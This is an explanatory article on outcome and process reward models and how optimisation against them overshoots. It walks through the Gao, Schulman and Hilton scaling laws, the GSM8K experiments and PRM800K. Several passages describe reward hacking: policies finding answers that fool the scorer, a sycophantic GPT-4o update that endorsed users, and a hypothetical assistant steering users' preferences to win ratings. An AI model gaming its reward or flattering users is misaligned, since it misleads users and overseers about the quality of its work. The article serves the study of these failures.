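# Outcome reward models, process reward models and ensembles of reward models

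## Reward models, what they score and how they are over-optimised

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, the reward, that estimates how good the answer is. Developers of large language models use reward models to pick the best of several answers and to train a language model to write answers that score well. In both cases, the language model that writes the answers is called the policy.

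An outcome reward model (ORM) gives one score to a complete answer. A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a written solution. An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models for the same output. Researchers developed all of these because a reward model's score is only an estimate of quality. A policy trained hard enough to maximise this score will drift towards answers where the estimate is wrong. The score then keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls, which is called overoptimisation.

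### Why developers train a scorer

An answer check is a computer program that tests an answer directly, for example by comparing a sum with the known result or running code against unit tests. Most requests to a language model have no such test. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives the example of "How helpful is this response?", a question that only a person who checks the response carefully can answer. Training requires far more of these judgements than people can supply, so developers collect a limited number, train a model to predict them, and optimise the prediction. The prediction is a proxy reward, a stand-in for the quality they want.

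Answer checks have since become a common reward for mathematics and code, but they have not replaced learned reward models. *Where and What to Reward* (2026) compared the two on small open models. Gains on open-ended tasks required a reward model, and training against a correctness verifier levelled off regardless of the prompts. The choice made little difference on mathematics and code, where training on chat prompts with a reward model came close to training on mathematics with verified answers.

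### Training from preferences and from correctness labels

The usual training data are pairwise preferences. A person sees two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. To turn such marks into scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each answer i has a score r_i, and that the probability of a judge preferring i to j is

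P(i preferred to j) = exp(r_i) / (exp(r_i) + exp(r_j)) = σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of three points 0.95. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible, by minimising the loss

−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

averaged over all pairs. If the model puts the chosen answer one point ahead, the loss on that pair is 0.31. If it puts the chosen answer one point behind, the loss is 1.31.

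A reward model is normally a pretrained language model with one small layer added, which converts its last internal state into a single number. Lambert points out in *Reward Modeling* that only differences between scores matter, because adding the same constant to every score leaves every probability unchanged. The zero point is therefore a convention. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained reward models on human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, and shifted the scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero.

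Where answers are right or wrong, developers can skip the pairs. They label each solution y = 1 if its final answer is correct and y = 0 if not, and train the model to output a probability p that the solution is correct. The loss is the cross-entropy

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)],

which is small when p is close to the label. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, trained their scorers this way on school arithmetic.

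Researchers use the term "outcome reward model" differently. Lambert reserves it for models trained on correctness labels, typically with a prediction after every token (a word or word fragment). In *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) apply it to any model that scores a complete response, including one trained on preferences. The wider sense is more useful for comparison with step scoring, because training on correctness labels and training on preferences both attach a single judgement to the whole answer.

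### One problem, scored as a whole and step by step

In a problem paraphrased from Cobbe and colleagues' dataset, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies, and 16 people share them equally. The task is to find how many each person eats. The table compares the dataset's solution (A) with an invented bad one (B) that happens to reach the same answer. The scores are also invented, to show the format.

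| Solution | Step | PRM score for the step | ORM score for the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 × 2 = 8 dozen cookies | 0.98 | |
| A | 8 × 12 = 96 cookies | 0.97 | |
| A | 96 ÷ 16 = 6 cookies each | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| B | 4 + 2 = 6, so 6 cookies each | 0.04 | 0.70 |

Solution B contains a trace error, a mistake in the reasoning, even though its final answer is right. Cobbe and colleagues noted that some of their training solutions had such errors but were labelled "correct" because the label depended only on the final answer. Training on these labels does not specifically teach an ORM to score B low. A PRM can learn to do so if its training data includes labels for individual steps. Step scores can also locate a mistake. If the solver had counted ten cookies to the dozen and arrived at five each, a low ORM score would indicate an error somewhere in the solution, while a PRM could show that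 it began at the second step.

For the same problem, an answer check compares the 6 at the end of each solution with a stored 6 and passes both. Unlike a reward model, it has no learned parameters, so confident prose cannot sway it, but it needs the stored answer. An ORM estimates whether the answer is right, and can do so even for a problem nobody has solved yet. Usually the check supplies the training labels and the ORM learns to predict its verdict. The ORM therefore inherits the check's inability to detect errors in the trace and adds errors of its own. Liu and colleagues say developers turn to learned scorers because many domains have no reference answers and because a verdict at the end of a long solution gives little guidance about its intermediate steps.

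### Two ways to use a score

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n. The policy produces n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. The policy's parameters don't change, but the returned answers follow a different distribution from the policy's own. A larger n means stronger optimisation of the reward model's score.

Researchers measure the strength of optimisation by the KL divergence (Kullback-Leibler divergence) between the new distribution π and the original π₀. It is the average of log[π(y) / π₀(y)] over answers y drawn from π. It equals zero when the two distributions match, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. For best-of-n the standard formula is

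KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The KL divergence between best-of-n and the policy can be derived by replacing each answer's score with its rank u among all the answers the policy could give, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single random answer has a uniform rank, with density 1, while the best of n answers has density n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of that second density over best-of-n answers, which is log n + (n − 1) times the average of log u. That average is −1/n, so the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. This is about 1.84 nats for n = 16 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000, and reaching 10 nats takes an n of about 60,000. Because KL grows only with the logarithm of n, applying a lot of optimisation with best-of-n requires a very large number of samples.

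*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula is an upper bound on the KL divergence, although many papers treat it as exact. In the paper's counterexample, a policy outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, and 1 earns the reward. Best-of-n can at most return 1 every time, so the KL divergence cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, however large n is. The formula gives 1.84 at n = 16 and keeps growing. The gap is small when the policy is unlikely to produce the same answer twice among the n samples, which generally holds for long texts.

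Reinforcement learning, the other use, changes the policy itself. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm in the early work was PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which keeps each single update small. Stiennon and colleagues did not optimise the bare score r(x, y) of a summary y for a post x. They optimised

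R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)],

where π₀ is the policy before reinforcement learning and β sets the price of moving away from it. Averaged over the policy's answers, the second term is β times the KL divergence, hence the name KL penalty. An answer that has become ten times more likely than it was at the start costs 2.3β. Stiennon and colleagues gave two purposes for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to those on which the reward model was trained.

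They also tested what happens when the penalty is too weak by training a series of policies against an early version of their reward model, with smaller and smaller β. Human labellers compared the resulting summaries with the reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, human preference fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the two became anti-correlated, with higher scores going to worse summaries.

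### The experiment of Gao, Schulman and Hilton

Human labels were too expensive for mapping this effect in detail, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the humans with a model. They took a 6-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences and treated its score as the true, or "gold", reward. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the answer it scored higher in each pair as preferred. They held out a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, by best-of-n or by PPO, and recorded the proxy and gold scores along the way. The policy was a GPT-3 model, so the results come from a long-superseded generation of systems.

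The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score climbed with it at first, reached a peak and fell. With d = √KL as the distance from the initial policy, and gold reward counted from zero at the start, two curves fitted the averages:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted separately for each method, and this β is not the coefficient of the KL penalty. Roughly, α describes how fast true quality improves at first and β how strongly the damage grows with distance. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) with a gold reward of α²/(4β), so halving β doubles both the distance to the peak and its height. The curve returns to its starting level at twice the peak distance, which is four times the KL at the peak. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at e times that distance,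 or about 7.4 times the KL at the peak.

Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they later ran the experiment to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve has a known flaw, which is that its slope is infinite at d = 0.

Larger proxy reward models led to higher gold scores. As the proxy grew, β fell smoothly, approximately with the logarithm of the parameter count, and under reinforcement learning the same α fit all sizes. More data also raised the gold score and reduced its decline, though the pattern was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Repeating the same data helped much less than adding new data. Training on 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686, against 0.693 for guessing. Four passes over those comparisons gave 0.684, while one pass over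 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

Other results were unexpected. The 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than the smaller one and gained less from optimisation, but it did not over-optimise the proxy more, since its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement, so KL is a poor measure for comparing the two methods. The methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead. The KL penalty did not improve the gold score attainable at a given KL distance and acted like stopping training earlier, though they warned that this result might depend heavily on their training settings.

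### Why the gold score falls

When an answer is chosen for its high score and the score is noisy, the answer is on average worse than its score suggests. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is likely to have overestimated the item's value. Similarly, the highest-scoring of many answers is likely to have a score that is too high. Gao and colleagues worked out the simplest case, in which the proxy score is the sum of the gold reward and independent noise, both normally distributed. The share of any gain in proxy score that is a gain in gold reward is then Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)), which is half when the two variances are equal.

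Noise of this kind makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score but never makes it fall. Gao and colleagues suggested that the gold score falls because the proxy fails on answers unlike those in its training data. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the proxy rewards length. Optimisation then produces answers longer than any in the training data, where extra words no longer help. If so, β mostly measures such failures, and it declines with model size because larger reward models are more reliable on unfamiliar answers. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not isolate the mechanism.

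### What a simulated truth cannot show

The gold reward is the output of a model trained on human preferences, which has its own errors. The experiment measures how far a proxy departs from that model, but not how far the model departs from people's judgements or how far people's recorded choices depart from what they want. Gao and colleagues named this as the main limitation of their work. In one example that illustrates it, they used a proxy of 12 million parameters and listed the answers that best-of-n selected, as n grew, for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

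| n | Selected answer, in brief | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused remark about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy model scored "tornado" above "sponge", the kind of error the experiment was designed to detect. The gold model scored "pothole" above "sponge", which counts as correct because gold scores are treated as the truth in this experiment. The example also shows that the smooth curves are averages over many prompts, since the gold score on a single prompt can rise and fall several times.

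There are other reasons to be cautious about applying these numbers to human judgement. The gold model and the proxies share an architecture and may resemble each other more than a proxy resembles a person. The labels contained no noise, whereas even the researchers in Stiennon and colleagues' project agreed with one another on only 73 per cent of comparisons. Gao and colleagues also considered their policies too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and expected that the curves might not hold for policies that could. Stiennon and colleagues had already observed the rise and fall with human judges, so that pattern does not depend on the simulation, although the exact form of the curves does.

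### What later work has added

Direct alignment algorithms, which train a policy directly on preference pairs, show the same pattern without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that the curve d(α − β log d) also fits these methods, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of a gold reward. This curve had half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n curve, fitted about as well, so their data do not show which of the two 2022 formulas is better.

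Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied the effect of the amount of data, for which the 2022 work had not established a clear law. As in that work, the gold reward came from a model, here one with 70 billion parameters. The proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and the number of comparisons, M, ranged from 600 to 300,000. The peak gold reward under best-of-n grew in line with √(log M), which increases by a factor of only 1.4 over that 500-fold range. For the smallest proxy, this fit explained 99.2 per cent of the variation, against 57 per cent for growth in proportion to M, though log M did almost as well at 99.0 per cent. A simplified theory supports the result. In it, the possible gain is at most proportional to the square root of either the KL or roughly log M, whichever is smaller. Optimising past a KL of about log M therefore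 brings no further benefit, and a developer who wants to optimise harder needs many times more comparisons.

One remedy is to collect human judgements on the policy's new answers and retrain the reward model as training proceeds. Gao and colleagues calculated from their curve that splitting a run into k such rounds should add βd log k to the final gold reward, if the constants stay the same in every round. Going from one round to two would then help as much as going from two to four. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports that retraining slows overoptimisation, but that each iteration helps less than the one before.

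The problem has also occurred in products. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update of its GPT-4o model that endorsed almost anything users told it, and withdrew it three days later. According to Lambert's *Lecture 9*, the training had included a reward model built on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that signal outweighed the main rewards. The update did well in the standard offline tests, and trial users preferred it. Some expert testers had felt that something was off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before release.

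Researchers have tried to improve on a single score for a whole answer in two ways. The first is to label individual steps, so that the reward reflects which parts of an answer deserve it. This is meant to correct cases like Solution B in the cookie example, which earns full marks from any scorer that looks only at the final number, however accurate that scorer is. The second is to train several reward models and treat disagreement among them as a warning. This addresses how far a score can be trusted once a policy is optimising against it, a problem that affects step scores as much as whole-answer scores.

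## Scoring answers and scoring steps on school word problems, 2021 and 2022

The comparison between scoring answers and scoring steps began with two experiments on the same school word problems. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI showed how much a learned scorer of whole solutions could improve a language model's performance. A year later, a team at DeepMind had people check the reasoning as well as the answers, and found that a policy can learn to reach right answers through wrong steps.

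### Picking the best of a hundred solutions

The problems come from GSM8K, a set of 8,500 word problems that take two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic to solve. Hired writers wrote the problems, and each comes with a solution in ordinary language. The GPT-3 models of the time did badly on them, because one mistake makes the later steps wrong. Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated from their early results that fine-tuning alone would require a model with 10^16 parameters to solve 80 per cent of the problems.

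They instead trained an ORM to score solutions. They first fine-tuned a policy on the human solutions, for only two passes over the data because longer training made its solutions too similar to give the ORM much choice. They then sampled 100 solutions from the policy for each of the 7,500 training problems, labelled each solution by whether its final number was correct, and trained the ORM on these roughly 750,000 labelled solutions. On the test problems, they used the ORM for best-of-n with n = 100.

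After every token, the ORM predicted the label of the finished solution. The loss was the squared error of each prediction, though cross-entropy worked about as well. An ORM that made only one prediction, at the end, learned faster at first but soon overfitted, and the token-by-token version overtook it. Cobbe and colleagues suspected that predicting throughout the solution pushes the ORM to judge the reasoning rather than memorise the answers.

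With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter policy and an ORM of the same size slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that answered once. The ORM thus improved results about as much as one would expect from a 30-fold increase in model size. However, writing and scoring 100 solutions with the small models takes very roughly seven times as much computation as one answer from the large one. With small training sets, the ORM did not help. OpenAI reported that the best system solved 55 per cent of a sample of problems on which a small group of children aged nine to twelve scored 60 per cent.

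The 6-billion-parameter system improved as it searched over more solutions, up to 400, then got worse. Cobbe and colleagues attributed the decline to solutions that fool the scorer. This is overoptimisation under best-of-n, at a KL divergence of about 5 nats by the standard formula. The gold reward is the stored answer, not a simulated judge. The researchers got better results by letting the top-scoring solutions vote on the final answer. The best number of voters was three to five with 100 solutions and about 30 with 3,200. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that extra candidates can also harm searches guided by newer outcome and process scorers.

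### A second measure of error

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) used a 70-billion-parameter model to study how often training on final answers leaves the reasoning wrong. They measured final-answer error, which is the share of test problems the system gets wrong. They also measured trace error, which covers only mistakes that an answer check would miss and is the share of correctly answered problems whose solutions contain a step that people judged wrong.

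Some policies started with only five worked examples in their prompt. Others trained on the human solutions in GSM8K, which is a form of process feedback because the policy learns to imitate every step. Reinforcement learning could follow. In each round, the policy wrote solutions, a filter kept some of them, and the policy trained on those. One filter kept solutions with the right final answer, another kept whichever of 96 solutions had the highest ORM score, and the third used a PRM to build a solution one step at a time, choosing each step from 96 candidates. At test time, every system wrote 96 solutions and chose an answer by majority vote or by a vote weighted by reward model scores.

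The PRM needed human labels. Of 91 applicants for the labeling work, 21 qualified by finding the first serious mistake in at least three of four trial solutions. They saw the problem, the reference solution and the policy's solution, and marked the first step that either stated something false or had to be undone to reach the right solution. All earlier steps counted as correct, and that step and all later ones as incorrect. After discarding the work of four annotators who disagreed too often with others, the team had 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions. Because they had so little data, they started the PRM from the trained ORM's parameters, so the two scorers were not independent.

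Two people judged each solution for trace error. Each range below runs from the mistakes both judges found to the mistakes at least one found.

| Training of the policy | Choice among 96 solutions | Trace error, % (range) | Final-answer error, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples | Majority vote | not measured | 41.5 |
| Five examples, then final-answer filter | Majority vote | 19.8 (7.9–31.7) | 23.5 |
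| Human solutions, then final-answer filter | Majority vote | 12.1 (4.6–19.6) | 20.2 |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 11.4 (4.8–18.0) | 22.3 |
| Five examples | ORM | not measured | 27.8 |
| Five examples, then final-answer filter | ORM | 12.4 (2.1–22.8) | 16.6 |
| Human solutions, then final-answer filter | ORM | 3.7 (0.5–6.9) | 14.2 |
| Human solutions | ORM | 4.4 (0.6–8.3) | 14.8 |
| Human solutions | PRM | 3.5 (0.5–6.5) | 14.1 |
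| Five examples, then ORM filter | ORM | 5.5 (2.6–8.4) | 13.8 |
| Human solutions, then ORM filter | ORM | 3.4 (0.0–6.8) | 12.7 |
| Human solutions, then PRM filter | PRM | 3.8 (0.5–7.1) | 12.9 |

### Level on answers, behind on reasoning

The clearest contrast is between the policy that learned from final answers after five examples and the one that learned from human solutions. Their final-answer errors were close, at 23.5 against 22.3 per cent with majority voting and 16.6 against 14.8 per cent with an ORM. The first policy needed far less supervision, with one to four tokens per problem instead of the hundreds in a written solution, but its trace error was much higher, at 19.8 against 11.4 per cent with voting and 12.4 against 4.4 per cent with an ORM.

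Outcome feedback did well on final answers because it selects for them, and because a wrong step in arithmetic usually leads to a wrong number. Keeping only solutions with the right final number therefore keeps mostly sound reasoning. But it also keeps every flawed solution that happens to end correctly, and the policy then trains on those solutions. One such policy was given a problem about a man who changes his face mask twice on each of three daily outings. It wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and still reached the right total.

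The trace figures are rough because the judges looked at only 200 solutions per system. An error rate of 12.4 per cent is about 25 solutions, and 4.4 per cent is about nine. That gap is too large to be sampling error alone, but the systems between 3.4 and 5.5 per cent differ by only a few solutions. Uesato and colleagues also picked the best of five training rounds by error on the test set, which makes the systems with reinforcement learning look slightly better than they are.

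For a policy trained on human solutions, replacing the ORM with the PRM lowered trace error from 4.4 to 3.5 per cent, a difference of about two solutions in 200. The experiment therefore gave clearer evidence for training a policy to imitate human steps than for training a reward model on human step labels. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), which used many more labels and harder problems, found a clear advantage for a PRM.

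### How an outcome scorer came to follow the steps

The ORM was trained only on outcome labels, but its predictions matched the annotators' step labels more often (85 per cent of the time) than they matched outcome labels (77 per cent). Uesato and colleagues suggested that checking the steps is easier for the ORM than working out the answer.

Some of the difference follows from how the labels work. Suppose a solution has eight steps, each correct with probability 0.9, and any mistake ruins the answer. A correct first step then leads to a right answer with probability 0.9^7, or 48 per cent, so the outcome label marks it as a failure about half the time. A wrong first step is always marked as a failure. Correct steps therefore get better labels on average, and an ORM that learns this average will score them higher. Because it cannot predict a mistake that the policy has yet to make, its scores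 for the early steps of a failed solution will often match the annotators' labels rather than the outcome label.

That cannot be the whole explanation, because the ORM also agreed more with the step labels than with the answer labels on the last step, when there was nothing left to predict. On that step, the two labels differ only if the answer is right and the reasoning is wrong. Cobbe and colleagues had shown one such solution, and their ORM gave it a low score. They also found that a small ORM could work well with a large policy, and took this as a hint that the ORM relied on coarse cues.

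This imitation made the ORM a better training filter than the final-answer check it had learned from. With five examples as the starting point, replacing the final-answer filter with the ORM filter cut trace error from 12.4 to 5.5 per cent and final-answer error from 16.6 to 13.8 per cent. Uesato and colleagues warned that this might be peculiar to mathematics, where bad reasoning seldom leads to the right answer. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly found that rewarding a scorer only for correct verdicts on outcomes also improved its written checks of the steps.

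### Two errors that cancel

One of the flawed solutions that Uesato and colleagues published concerns Sam, who wants to sell 120 crates of bread in a week. He sells 20, 15, 12 and 18, a total of 65, so he misses his target by 55. The policy incorrectly added the sales up to 55 and subtracted this from 120 to get 65, which should have been its figure for the shortfall. It then treated the 65 as the number of crates sold, subtracted again, and answered 55. Either mistake alone would have given 65, but together they gave the right answer because the wrong total happened to equal the true shortfall.

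| Step of the solution | ORM label | PRM label |
|---|---|---|
| 120 − 20 − 15 − 12 − 18 | correct | correct |
| 120 − 55 = 65 | correct | incorrect |
| He sold only 65, so he was off by 120 − 65 = 55 | correct | incorrect |
| Final answer: 55 | correct | incorrect |

A final-answer filter can keep this solution, and the policy then learns to write more like it. An ORM receives four labels that reward the faulty addition, but it can still learn to give the second step a low score if solutions with similar errors rarely reach the right answer. A PRM gets the correction directly from this one example.

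### The case for supervising steps

One reason to score steps is the credit assignment problem, the difficulty of working out which of many decisions caused a success or failure. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) traces the problem to work by Marvin Minsky in 1961 and gives the example of a five-step solution with an error in the third step. Outcome training may penalise all five steps, and the policy has to compare many solutions to learn that the third step caused the failure.

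Researchers dispute how much step labels help with credit assignment. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proved that, under standard assumptions about how well the data cover the possible solutions, reinforcement learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from steps. The theorem treats the outcome as the sum of the true rewards for the steps, which does not fit Sam's solution because its mistakes do not affect the final answer. The result therefore weakens the credit assignment argument for step labels but not the argument that they catch hidden errors.

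Reasoning errors behind a correct answer matter when someone will use the reasoning. A tutor can discard explanations with wrong answers, but it is harder to find the faulty explanations among those with correct answers. Sound steps may also make a score more trustworthy. When Uesato and colleagues let a system decline the 30 per cent of problems on which its chosen solution scored lowest, final-answer error fell about fivefold for policies trained on human solutions (in one case from 14.1 to 2.7 per cent), but only threefold for the policy given five examples and then trained on final answers.

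Stuhlmüller and Byun made a broader case for supervising process in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), an essay for Ought, which was then building an AI research assistant. Ought defines a process-based system as one that divides a task into parts people understand, with people supervising the reasoning in each part. An outcome-based system learns only from the final result. Many important tasks have no result available to learn from. A 30-year forecast, for example, can't be graded for 30 years. People already trust some work because of the method used. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan, without having seen similar telescopes succeed.

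The essay's other argument, about safety, is that any measure of results is a proxy, and a capable enough system may find it easier to corrupt the measurement than to do the task well. Uesato and colleagues describe an assistant that is trained on users' overall satisfaction and learns to steer users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead rate each action by itself, the assistant could still take an action that changes users' preferences, but training would not reward that action for its effect on later ratings.

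School arithmetic cannot test this, because no step in a sum can influence the person who marks it. The experiment supports the narrower claim that outcome feedback leaves errors in the reasoning. Stuhlmüller and Byun also conceded that a system tuned as a whole to a single measure will almost always score better on that measure than a system of separately supervised parts, as had happened in computer vision and language processing. They therefore expected strong pressure to abandon process-based systems.

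### Whether people can judge the steps

All of this assumes that people can recognise a good step, which was not easy even on GSM8K. For trace error, two judges agreed on 87 per cent of solutions, but most of the solutions were fine, so two careless judges would also have agreed most of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.34, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The two figures imply chance agreement of about 80 per cent. Kappa was 0.915 in the training data, where the annotators had to find the first mistake in solutions to problems the policy usually got wrong. Uesato and colleagues explained that a wrong final answer usually comes with an obvious mistake, while errors behind a right answer can be subtle. So human judgement was weakest on the solutions for which a step label adds something to an answer check. One of five randomly chosen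 "trace errors" in their appendix was, in their view, a correct solution that an annotator had rejected over a blank line.

Steps are harder to judge in more complex tasks. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, imagines an AI system that is designing an aeroplane and proposes to ask a bolt supplier what temperature it tempers its steel at. A reviewer who has not followed the project can tell that the question is reasonable, but not whether it is the one among thousands of similar questions that would move the design forward. To judge that, the reviewer might have to redo much of the work. Training on such reviews also rewards proposals for looking better than they are, and where the reviewer cannot check the facts, the explanations may drift into disinformation. Byrnes was responding to Holden Karnofsky's version of process-based supervision, in which the system may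 think unobserved for hours between proposals, but these points apply to any scheme in which a person judges the steps. He accepted that the scheme would stop training from rewarding small real-world power grabs, and he thought proposals that look better than they are were a lesser danger.

People may also reject good steps that they do not understand. Byrnes's example is move 37 by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Commentators at first thought the move was a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game. A policy that needed their approval for each move would have learned to avoid it. A mild form of this problem occurred on GSM8K. When Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to rewrite faulty steps, some rewrote them to resemble the reference solution even where the policy was following a different, valid method. Uesato and colleagues consider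 it a merit of process feedback that it selects for reasoning people can follow, but Byrnes considers this a drawback, which he thought might be nonexistent for the systems of 2023 and prohibitive for systems that understand more than their reviewers do.

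## Let's Verify Step by Step: the test with human step labels

Uesato and colleagues had fewer than 10,000 step labels, and their PRM barely beat their ORM. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Hunter Lightman, Karl Cobbe and others at OpenAI repeated the comparison with about 80 times as many labels, a stronger model and harder problems. They found that a PRM can pick right answers more often than an ORM, even though the ORM is trained on whether final answers are right.

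The problems came from MATH, a dataset of 12,500 high-school competition problems at five difficulty levels. The policy was base GPT-4, before any training on human feedback. The team trained it further on mathematical text and taught it to write one step per line, then left it unchanged. They compared the reward models only by best-of-n, checking the answer in the solution each one picked.

### What the labellers marked

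The labellers were mostly doctoral students in mathematics and physics who wanted work like a teaching assistant's at slightly better pay, according to Lightman (2023), in *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision*, a talk about the project. They saw the correct final answer to each problem but no reference solution, because the team did not want to bias them towards one method. Each step received one of three labels:

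- **Neutral:** the step is correct, reasonable in context and contains only computations that are easy to verify.
- **Positive:** the step meets all those conditions and also makes progress towards the solution.
- **Negative:** any other step.

Under these rules, labelers mark a correct step as negative if it makes a leap that is hard to check. The labels therefore reflect both whether the reasoning is right and how easily a person can follow it.

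One solution in the dataset looks for the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000. The labeller marked the first step neutral because it only restates the task, which is correct but makes no progress. The third step writes 200,000 as 2⁵ × 10⁴, which equals 320,000, so the labeller marked it negative. The labeller stopped there and left the remaining 13 steps unlabelled.

Labeling steps only up to the first error kept the comparison with outcome labels simple. Both kinds of label show that every step of a correct solution is right and that an incorrect solution contains a mistake, so the step labels add only the mistake's location. The rule also kept the human effort similar, since without an answer key a person can only reject a solution by finding a mistake in it.

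To qualify, labellers had to agree with the researchers on at least 75 per cent of 30 test questions, and they faced further hidden checks during the work. This care seems to matter, because *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that PRMs that output a score directly were highly sensitive to random flips in some of the labels.

The team collected 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. After they removed quality checks and unfinished work, about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions remained for training, and they released the data as PRM800K. To get enough problems, they moved 4,500 of MATH's 5,000 test problems into the training set and tested on the other 500, which later researchers use as a standard test called MATH-500. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes human step labels as expensive and limited in scale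 but still a benchmark for other ways of producing labels. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026), for example, used PRM800K to measure the accuracy of automatic labels.

### Showing people the mistakes that fool the scorer

Labelling a solution with an obvious mistake does little to improve a PRM. For most of the project, the team therefore used a form of active learning, selecting solutions that the current PRM got wrong. They sampled many solutions to each problem from the policy, ranked them with the PRM, and sent labellers the highest-scoring ones whose final answers were wrong. The PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each of these. After each of ten rounds, the team retrained the PRM on all the labels collected so far.

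As a result, only 13 per cent of the solutions from these rounds reached the correct answer, although 74 per cent of the labelled steps were correct. In an early trial, labellers had compared alternative next steps and written their own when all of them were bad. They spent much of their time on long solutions whose steps were reasonable but made no progress towards an answer, so the team dropped that method after collecting about 5 per cent of the data.

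### From step scores to one solution score

The PRM estimates, after each step, the probability that the step is correct. Best-of-n needs a single score per solution, so the team multiplied these probabilities, counting neutral steps as correct. Because labelling stopped at the first error, the PRM learned how likely a step is to be correct when all the earlier ones are. The product of these conditional probabilities is the probability that the whole solution is correct, even if mistakes in different steps are not independent.

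Two other simple rules are the minimum and the mean. The table applies all three to invented scores.

| Step scores | Product | Minimum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99, 0.98, 0.55, 0.97, 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Five steps at 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Fourteen steps at 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The mean barely separates the solution with one doubtful step from the one with five fairly safe steps. If the doubtful step fell to 0.10, the mean would be 0.81, while the product and the minimum would drop to about 0.1. One wrong step can invalidate a proof, so the mean suits mathematics poorly. The minimum depends only on the weakest step. The product includes the doubt about every step, so it also penalises length. The fourteen-step solution has no weak step but gets the lowest product in the table.

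In the OpenAI experiment, it made little difference whether a solution's score was the product or the minimum of its step scores. With the product, 78.2 per cent of the test problems were solved, and with the minimum, 77.6 per cent. When neutral steps were counted as incorrect, the figures were 77.4 per cent for the product and 77.8 per cent for the minimum. The best and worst of these results differ by four problems out of 500. The results are probably similar because a confident PRM scores a bad step close to zero, which pulls both the product and the minimum close to zero.

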